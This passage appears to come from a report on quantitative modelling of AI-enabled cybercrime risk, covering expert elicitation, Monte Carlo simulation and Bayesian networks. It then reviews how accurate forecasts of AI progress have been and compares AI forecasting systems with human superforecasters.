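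Step 5 uses the test result. The experts see about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they might estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware using a model that could reliably solve that task but none of the harder ones. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Then they discuss and revise their answers under the IDEA protocol. A company can then use a new model's benchmark score to look up the estimates without consulting the experts again.

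For step 6, the modellers turn each expert's answers into a curve that shows how likely the expert thinks each value is. For probabilities they use a Beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and can lean either way. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a stretched version called PERT. If it runs from a to b with a most likely value of m, its mean is

(a + 4m + b)/6

An expert whose curve runs from 10 to 90 attackers and peaks at 20 therefore has a mean of 30.

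A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the experts' estimates. It picks an expert at random, draws one value from each of that expert's curves, multiplies the values to get an annual loss, and repeats this many times. The results might support a statement such as "if a model scores above this level, we are 90 percent confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion".

The spread of results shows how unsure the experts are about the average loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably underestimates the total when much of it comes from rare, enormous losses, which they would model separately.

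### Nine models of AI-aided cyberattack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, but only nine took part, and those nine covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates for that scenario, covering ten quantities at five levels of difficulty. For the other eight scenarios, language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates.

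The researchers considered more than 20 benchmarks and chose Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. When they ran the final simulations in October 2025, they estimated that the best models scored about 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with those models than without AI, and the increase was largest for amateur phishing. Expected losses rose further when the researchers assumed a model that could solve every task. The main factor behind the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

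Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought the AI tools of the time might hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded some high values and lowered the average. At least part of the fall therefore came from how they expressed uncertainty.

The choice of experts also made a big difference. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in losses than the simulated experts' did, in places by more than a factor of ten. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, their totals are lower than human estimates would imply. But the humans also made some odd judgements. One gave an estimate that was about a third of the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of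 difficulty.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and think the results are more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. They also assumed that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, so a company can't use the models to estimate how much its safeguards reduce the risk. Adding a probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards would be straightforward, but including the response of defenders, who can use AI too, would be harder.

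Few other models of this kind are public. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* is one, and it covers self-spreading attacks similar to WannaCry and NotPetya.

### Asking experts for the total

Splitting the question into steps may not give a better answer. Commenting on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a summary of SaferAI's work posted on the forum LessWrong, Fabien suggested describing the new model to experts and asking them to estimate the annual damage directly. He argued that experts would then allow for effects the formula leaves out, such as many more criminals trying an attack that becomes very profitable, and companies improving their defences once they lose enough money.

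The SaferAI team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and cited older studies in which splitting a question gave better estimates. They also worried that experts answering the broad question may each imagine a different scenario. An explicit model also shows where the risk comes from, which helps in choosing a safeguard.

Experts agree more readily on narrow questions, but Fabien didn't think this was a good reason to split a risk estimate into steps. If experts agree on every step but still disagree about the total, he wrote, they must disagree about how to combine the steps, and the organiser has hidden that disagreement by choosing the formula. This seems right. The team accepted that it hadn't compared estimating the total directly with estimating the steps, and said it would like to use both. A release panel could do that with little extra work by asking for the total first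 and the steps afterwards. If the two answers differ by a factor of ten, the panel can discuss why.

### When one capability drives every step

A small example with invented numbers shows how the multiplication works. Suppose that fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a year at a certain scam without AI. Each attempt has to pass three steps: the message gets through the spam filter, the victim believes it, and the victim's bank releases the payment. Each step succeeds 20 percent of the time, and a successful scam brings in $10,000. The expected annual loss is

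1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × $10,000 = $80,000

With a new model, the experts expect 2,000 attempts a year and a 40 percent chance of success at each step:

2,000 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × $10,000 = $1,280,000

The loss is 16 times as high, although no single input has more than doubled.

But the experts aren't sure about the 40 percent. They think the model is equally likely to be strong at deception, with each step succeeding 60 percent of the time, or weak, with each step succeeding 20 percent of the time. A simulation that treats the steps as independent in effect picks strong or weak at random for each step. But the same model writes the message, persuades the victim and coaches the victim on what to tell the bank, so the success rate is either 60 percent for all three steps or 20 percent for all three.

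| Annual loss | Probability with a separate coin for each step | Probability with one coin |
|---|---|---|
| $160,000 | 12.5 percent | 50 percent |
| $480,000 | 37.5 percent | 0 |
| $1,440,000 | 37.5 percent | 0 |
| $4,320,000 | 12.5 percent | 50 percent |
| Average | $1,280,000 | $2,240,000 |

With separate coins, high and low values tend to cancel out, so the simulation produces too narrow a range. It also produces too low an average. If the company delayed any launch with more than a 20 percent chance of causing $2 million in losses, it would go ahead based on the first calculation but delay based on the second.

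The distortion grows with the number of steps. If three steps are each uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 3.3 if the errors are independent, and by a factor of 8 if they all go in the same direction. With ten steps, these factors rise to about 9 and 1,024.

Murray and colleagues account for some of the links between estimates. They ask for the probability that an attacker completes each step, assuming the attacker has completed the one before. They use one expert's answers throughout each draw, so a pessimist's high estimates stay together, and they fix the benchmark score in advance. But the simulation still draws each of the expert's values separately. An expert who doubts that a benchmark reflects real skill has the same doubt about every step, and the simulation treats it as several unrelated doubts. The models also leave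 out the link between success and effort, although more people would presumably attempt a scam that works.

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) describes how modellers can build in such links by making a simulation's draws follow a chosen pattern of dependence. A copula, for example, can make quantities rise and fall together while keeping each one's own distribution. However, someone has to estimate the strength of each link, and Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that the number of pairs grows from ten for five quantities to 45 for ten. They say that most current models assume independence, which is rarely justified. The SaferAI team left out copulas because badly estimated links might do more harm than good.

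A company without good data on how the steps are linked could at least run the simulation twice, once treating the steps as independent and once treating them as fully correlated. If both runs lead to the same release decision, the company doesn't need to estimate the links.

### Starting from a risk threshold

A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause directly. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. In the scam example, "strong at deception" would be one cause with arrows to all three steps. If a red-team result raised the probability that the model is strong at deception from 50 to 80 percent, the probabilities of all three steps would change together, and the expected loss would rise from $2.24 million to about $3.5 million.

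Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, but they start with a particular attack and trace how it could lead to a loss. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, start with the risk threshold and ask what evidence would show that a model had crossed it.

Jackson and colleagues found that most AI companies define their cyber thresholds by what a model can do. Anthropic's refers to the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks, but the company doesn't specify how much enhancement is significant. The start-up Magic sets one threshold at a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find unknown software flaws. Meta starts from outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams. The researchers argue that thresholds should be quantitative, even if the estimates are uncertain,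 so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one.

In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues say that a network of this kind could trigger a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit once the estimated probability is high enough, but they don't propose a threshold. Their case study breaks AI-aided phishing into measurable quantities, including the realism of the messages, how well attackers tailor them to victims, and the countermeasures. The network can also include defences as causes, which the nine cyber models don't do in any detail.

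These networks quickly become unwieldy as causes are added. The modeller needs eight probabilities for an effect with three yes-or-no causes, and 1,024 for one with ten. Standard networks also can't contain loops. If more scams lead banks to tighten their checks, and tighter checks then reduce scams, the modeller has to leave out part of that cycle or use a more complicated method.

In the tax-letter case, a network built around a threshold suits the company's decision about whether to delay the launch, while a step-by-step model of one scam is better for comparing a filter with stricter account checks.

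### What the totals leave out

Jackson and colleagues based their paper on a 2026 workshop with 22 experts in fields including AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling. One of the main concerns there was incomplete coverage. A modeller who chooses nine scenarios from hundreds leaves out the losses from all the others, so many totals may be only lower bounds.

A lower bound on losses can justify delaying a release, but it can't justify going ahead. If the company's limit is $2 million and its chosen scenarios add up to $3 million, the total is already over the limit, and the missing scenarios can only raise it. If the chosen scenarios add up to $1 million, the full total could still exceed the limit. However, the nine cyber models don't give strict lower bounds, because they leave out safeguards and most of the response from defenders, and so may overstate the losses in the scenarios they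 cover.

Test scores also don't correspond exactly to the quantities in a risk model. Evaluators design tests to be repeatable, usually under simplified conditions, whereas real attackers adapt and face many different targets. Amateur phishing, for example, had the largest increase of the nine scenarios, but Murray and colleagues had no suitable benchmark for social engineering, the manipulation of people that phishing depends on. The estimates for phishing therefore relied on tests of hacking. Expert judgement has to fill such gaps, but according to the workshop paper, relying on it too heavily hides the weaknesses of the tests.

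The third problem is that modellers have no outcomes to check their estimates against, as with panels' forecasts of rare disasters. Waiting for a catastrophe to validate the models would defeat their purpose.

The workshop paper suggests several partial remedies:

- **Use several models.** If models with different assumptions give similar results, the results are more credible. If they don't, the modellers learn which assumptions matter. Two models may disagree about annual losses and still agree that a filter would help more than account checks, which could be all the company needs to know.
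- **Vary the inputs.** If doubling the number of attackers hardly changes the decision, an error there matters little. Modellers can also use Shapley values, which divide an increase among its causes, to see whether the ranking of causes stays the same when the experts change. In the scam example, attempts and the three steps each doubled, so each accounts for a quarter of the increase on a logarithmic scale.
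- **Check the parts.** A randomised trial like Active Site's can test one step of a model even if nobody can test the total.
- **Keep a list of assumptions.** The modellers can then revise an estimate when a stronger AI model or a new type of attack makes one of them out of date, instead of waiting for an annual review.

Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before such trials. One of their models already predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, ransomware groups that both steal and encrypt data will attack more often. Outsiders could check this, because the increase should be large enough for security firms to see in their records. Even then, it would be hard to identify the cause, because AI and cybercrime are both changing quickly.

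The SaferAI team compares its work to the first large study of nuclear accident probabilities, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Critics attacked the estimates, and the commission partly rejected the findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the large failures regulators worried about, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with minor faults. The comparison is encouraging, but reactor engineers could list the main parts of a reactor and how each might fail, and nobody can yet do that for a general-purpose AI model.

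## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

Nobody can yet check a model of catastrophic losses against real losses, but people have made narrower forecasts about AI for years, and the outcomes of many are now known. Most are about AI capabilities, which forecasters have usually underestimated.

### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

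Four of those questions tracked AI performance. For three, participants predicted the best AI scores on the tests MATH (problems from mathematics competitions), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long reading passages). For the fourth, they predicted when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

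| Question | Superforecasters' probability for the actual result | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| MMLU | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| QuALITY | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Average | 9.7 percent | 24.6 percent |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Climate technology is probably part of the reason. The experts were more optimistic about it than the superforecasters, and their optimism was mistaken. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. So the experts may have done better on AI because they understood it better, or only because specialists tend to expect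 a lot of the technology in their field.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend formula. A company could calculate the trend forecast for each of its own questions before it convenes a panel, and ask anyone whose forecast differs to explain why.

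The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved short-run questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. People who had forecast well were about as worried about catastrophe as those who had forecast badly. The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on long-run risk to believe, but these results did not help it do so. If one panellist puts the chance of a billion-dollar fraud at 0.1 percent and another puts it at 10 percent, their records at forecasting benchmarks may not help in choosing between them.

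### When AI matched the virologists

The Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity panel made a larger error about timing. Most of its members didn't expect AI to match the top team of virologists until after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached another capability on its list, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

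This doesn't refute the panel's estimate of how such a model would change the risk of an epidemic. Each panellist made two separate forecasts, one about when AI would match the virologists and one about the risk in 2028 if it did so by early 2026, and could be badly wrong about the first but right about the second. What happens in 2028 won't show whether the estimate was right either, because even if the panel's 1.5 percent is exactly right, there is a 98.5 percent chance that no such epidemic will happen.

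The timing error does undermine the panel's baseline of 0.3 percent. A panellist's overall forecast should be an average of her forecasts with and without the condition, weighted by how likely she thinks the condition is. Suppose she gives it a 5 percent chance. If r is the risk without it, then

0.3 = 0.05 × 1.5 + 0.95 × r

so r is about 0.24 percent. Her baseline is mostly a forecast for a world in which AI hasn't matched the virologists. Once she learns that it has, she should move to 1.5 percent, unless the way it happened gives her a reason to change that number too.

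A model passing the test early might well give the forecaster a reason to change her 1.5 percent estimate. That estimate also covered the wider progress she assumed would come with such a model. But a model can pass early just because the test was easier for language models than she thought, while the other steps towards a weapon are as hard as before. The organisers would have to go back to the same people, tell them what o3 can and can't do, and ask again.

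### Forecasts of OpenAI's own risk levels

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey with questions much closer to those a release decision raises. Around the end of 2024, it invited people to predict what would happen in AI by the end of 2025, and 421 answered. In its analysis, the research group Epoch AI describes the respondents as fairly junior. Of the 73 percent who claimed professional or academic experience in AI, most had five years or less. Respondents also expected fast progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

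| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55 percent | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35 percent | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5 percent | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2 percent | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |

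These forecasts are much better than the tournament's, though the near-perfect one for FrontierMath makes the group look slightly more accurate than it was. While people were still answering, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score to about 24 percent. The median forecast was well below the final result before the announcement and somewhat above it afterward, so the errors partly cancelled out. Some respondents also gave ranges they were 80 percent sure of. For the five benchmarks, between 70 and 87 percent of these ranges contained the result, which is decent calibration.

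The respondents' forecasts for Cybench, a hacking test, were off by 20 points. Based on the reasons that a few dozen of them gave, Epoch AI concludes that some hadn't extended the existing trend. Others had assumed that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, which might bring more scrutiny.

Four more questions were about how likely OpenAI was to raise its own risk ratings. Under its 2023 safety framework, the company rated the risk from its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas.

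| Area | Change in question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60 percent | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30 percent | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65 percent | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40 percent | Void |

This is the closest thing to a public test of whether people can forecast a developer's risk classifications. The median forecasts on the three questions that resolved have an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent each time. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters by. All three resolved as yes, and the forecasts implied a 12 percent chance of that if the questions were independent, so the result wasn't extremely surprising.

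For a "high" rating on biological and similar weapons, a model had to either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or meaningfully help anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course. Many respondents thought the expert condition would be hard to meet, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also doubted that a model could meet the condition for beginners, which GPT-5.2 seemed to have done by the end of 2025. Some respondents had also expected OpenAI to understate the risk, but Epoch AI gives this less weight because OpenAI had the same incentive to understate risk in the other areas.

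A company's rating of its model depends on the company's judgement as well as on the model, so these respondents also had to predict OpenAI's conduct. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, which voided the fourth question. A company that wants forecasters to test its classifications should copy the definition of each level into the question, so that a later change to the framework doesn't void the forecast.

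### The record up to late 2026

LEAP's experts have continued to underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a survey wave from late 2025, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers one from the following spring. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, collected other wrong forecasts, including his own, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and that AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

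| Who and when | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, November–December 2025 | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems | 14 percent in 2026, 33 percent by the end of 2030 | 33 percent just after the survey closed |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Longest software tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours of expert work | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
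| Todd, August 2025 | Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32 percent | 94 percent by September |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks because the test set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them.

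Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a very rapid takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom OpenAI had credited with acceleration forecasting for GPT-4, co-wrote it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as the scenario described, and later raised this to 75 percent. Leaders of AI companies were also too optimistic, but by less than their critics supposed. In Todd's view, a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

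The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054, Todd reports. Such problems include the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. In September, OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Problem about the equations of fluid flow.

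The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved two months later. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof he had developed with Anthropic's Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean certified it the next day. The forecasting platform Metaculus had predicted a proof in the 2040s as of July, and in 2035 just before the proof appeared. Five weeks before the proof, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested "maybe 2050". Even Anthropic seems to have been surprised. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the company said in August it didn't expect its methods to lead to a proof.

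AI solved two Millennium Problems in 2026, but some forecasters who didn't expect this may still get excellent scores. In August and September 2025, LEAP's panellists estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially help to, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The question counts only solutions recognised by the Clay Institute, which waits at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he put the chance for 2027 at 2 percent solely because of this delay, and he will almost certainly be right.

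The rules could affect the 2030 forecasts as well. LEAP's experts and superforecasters both gave a median of about 20 percent, while Mayland gave 40. The Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium Problem that the Clay Institute has recognised as solved, took seven years from publication to recognition. If Navier–Stokes takes as long, the 2030 question will resolve as no, and the panel's 20 percent will score better than Mayland's 40, even though Mayland's view of AI was more accurate. Readers would need to know about this delay to interpret the scores correctly.

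### Why forecasters expected too little

Some of the experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten think the forecasters' misses need no explanation. Events that a good forecaster gives a 5 percent chance should happen one time in 20. AI's abilities also tend to improve together, so a long list of misses may amount to a single one.

How badly the superforecasters did in the tournament depends on whether the four results were independent. Suppose that each probability in the tournament's table is the chance of a result at least as good as the actual one. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, which is too small to put down to bad luck. If the same advance in language models was behind all four, the chance could be as high as that of the least likely result, 2.3 percent, or one in 43. The forecasts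 would still be bad in that case, but much more forgivable.

But one unexpected advance can't easily explain why forecasts kept missing even when forecasters started again from newer data. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, describes forecasts he commissioned in 2021 for the best MATH score in mid-2022. Forecasters predicted 12.7 percent, and the result was 50.3 percent. The tournament's participants knew about some of that jump and still expected too little progress. LEAP's experts, forecasting in 2025 and 2026, knew about all the progress up to then and also expected too little. If the only problem were a surprise in 2022, the later panels' forecasts should have been too high about as often as they were too low. Progress may have beaten expectations by chance for five years in a row, but a fault in how people forecast AI seems more likely.

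Some forecasts about AI have relied on out-of-date information. In July 2022, a model called Minerva raised the best score on the MATH benchmark from 7 to 50 percent. In the tournament's first stage, held around the same time, superforecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that the best score would exceed 55 percent by 2024, apparently because many hadn't taken Minerva into account. They later raised their forecasts. The Metaculus date for the Riemann hypothesis had a similar weakness. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that many people on Metaculus don't update their forecasts, so they probably expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

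The AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Outdated data explains only part of the error. The survey gave respondents a starting total of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, while the total in December 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but even tripling the correct total gives only $19.2 billion.

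A company running a release panel can do more about this than an outside organiser, because it knows its own results before anyone else. One participant in the 2022 tournament wrote under Steinhardt's post that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public. The company could include such scores in its briefing to a release panel bound by a confidentiality agreement.

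The most persuasive explanation concerns base rates, which are how often similar events happened in the past. Good forecasters usually start with a base rate and adjust it slightly for the case at hand. That works when the future resembles the past. Mayland estimated that the Millennium Problems had been open for about a century on average and noted that mathematicians had solved one of them. But those mathematicians worked without AI, so their record is weak evidence of how fast an AI mathematician will work. Mayland's forecast was well above the panel's median because he also gave weight to a statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that his company might be a year and a half from a solution.

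Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI may be a field where this usual method works less well than reasoning from one big idea, such as scaling laws, the observed regularities in how models improve with more computing power and data. In other fields, forecasters who reason that way tend to do badly. Still, the tournament gives a reason not to discard past data altogether, since a plain trend line did at least as well as the participants. Choosing the right trend is harder. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued.

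He also admits that he misjudged the shape of the curve. If a score rises from 2 to 4 percent in six months, a forecaster who expects it to keep gaining two points every six months will predict 10 percent after another year and a half, while one who expects it to keep doubling will predict 32 percent. The doubling has to slow as the score nears 100 percent, but in the early stages the two forecasts can differ by a factor of about three.

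The choice of questions probably makes AI progress seem faster. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions that the forecaster Ajeya Cotra made in January 2026. By August, AI was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics and roughly on track in logistics, where no AI agent was yet close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI.

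Forecasters' tendency to underestimate AI progress matters most when a release panel considers other companies' models. The company has already measured what its own model can do, but the panel has to guess how soon a rival will match it. If the panellists say 12 months, the rival may take less time, judging by past forecasts, and delaying the release would then prevent less harm than they think.

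### Far fewer forecasts of harm have resolved

Almost none of this record tests forecasts of harm. The tournament included questions about bioweapons and nuclear weapons, but where unlikely events didn't happen, the outcomes are little help in judging whether their probability was 0.1 or 1 percent. OpenAI's "high" rating describes what its models might help someone do, so that question could resolve as yes without anyone being hurt.

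A company also cannot assume that people who underestimate capabilities underestimate harm to the same degree. In the Active Site trial, language models gave novices no significant advantage at laboratory work, although o3 had already matched top virologists on a written test. Forecasts of wider effects on society have been mixed. The AI Digest's respondents expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right.

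Forecasts of cybercrime will be the easiest to check. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity panels can draw on decades of breach reports and records of software flaws, whereas there have been effectively no sophisticated modern biological attacks. Experts on biological risk therefore have to reason about attacks that have never happened, and there may be no outcomes to check their forecasts against.

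One way to get more evidence is to forecast disasters of several sizes. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project whose forecasts range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. Smaller losses are common enough to observe, and Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger risks from them.

In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on distant ones, which is a reason for caution about using short-term accuracy to judge long-term forecasts. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030, including one on the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. Both superforecasters and experts expected about two.

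## Whether AI forecasters can replace the panel

People made nearly all of the forecasts in that record, and a company has to recruit and brief human forecasters, then wait for their answers. The Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that human superforecasters may need a week for a single forecast and charge over $10,000 for it. FutureSearch, a start-up with an AI forecasting system, needs about ten minutes and charges a few dollars. A company that has just trained a large model can easily afford $10,000, but a week is a long time if its engineers produce a new release candidate every few days.

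Speed also affects how many questions the company can ask. Suppose that in the tax-letter case it is considering three launch dates, two versions of the filter and two sets of account checks, and wants forecasts of ten kinds of harm for each combination, which makes 120 conditional forecasts. LEAP's experts spent about eight minutes on each question. At that rate, each panellist would need about 16 hours. An AI system could answer all 120 questions overnight, and again after the next change to the model.

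### How an AI forecasting system works

Such a system is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that leads it through a research process. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the system of one start-up, Cassi AI, which works roughly like this:

1. It splits the question into sub-questions and writes search queries.
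2. It retrieves up-to-date material and filters out whatever is irrelevant or old.
3. Several models each make a forecast.
4. Another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

Sub-questions for the filter question might include how often court filings name the software a fraudster used and how soon fraudsters started using earlier models.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test of FutureSearch's system on whether the rate of colds in the US will halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents (helper models that each take part of the task) and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7 percent. Its reasons included that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that 50 years of work on vaccines had failed. Its answer also included a warning that the US doesn't routinely count colds, so a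 fall might be impossible to verify. A question writer would want to know this before sending the question to a human panel.

Developers can also test these systems repeatedly on past events, which is impossible with people. They give the system only the information available on some past date, ask about later events whose outcomes they know, then change the instructions and try again. This works only if the underlying model didn't learn the outcomes in training.

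### ForecastBench in July 2026

Half of the questions on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and regularly updated data such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because many of them require judgement about one-off events, whereas dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data and calculating base rates.

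AI systems caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the institute reported that Cassi's system had also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On both question types combined, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

"Indistinguishable" means that a statistical test did not reject equal accuracy, but a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41 percent of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute says that the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

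### Contests on live questions

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest in which hundreds of entrants forecast the same events, such as changes in the oil price and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. In the one that ended on 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system and estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

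The human entrants may not have been the world's best forecasters. The cup also gives the most points to whoever is closest to the truth for longest, which probably favours a program that can update its forecasts every day. A company that needs one good forecast before a launch gains little from daily updates.

Metaculus runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals:

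| Season | AI team's score (0 = equal) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference in the summer of 2026 was far too small to show that the professionals were better (p = 0.935). But four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system. A team of all 274 AI entrants scored −12.08, so a company that averaged whatever systems it could find would do much worse than one that picked ten good ones.

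de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says he has changed his mind. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and he now thinks they are close. He has been working with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters.

### The human baseline and the market price

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the claim of parity on ForecastBench. It has a commercial reason to do so, but its objections deserve an answer.

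Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores date from July 2024. The superforecasters answered once, largely alone and with little updating, although experiments have shown that teams of forecasters do better than individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its comparison grows less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

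This objection largely does not apply to Metaculus's comparison, because the professionals and the AI systems forecast in the same season. Good Judgment cited Metaculus to support its own position, because the professionals had led "by a large margin". That was true until mid-2025, but by the summer of 2026 the margin had almost disappeared.

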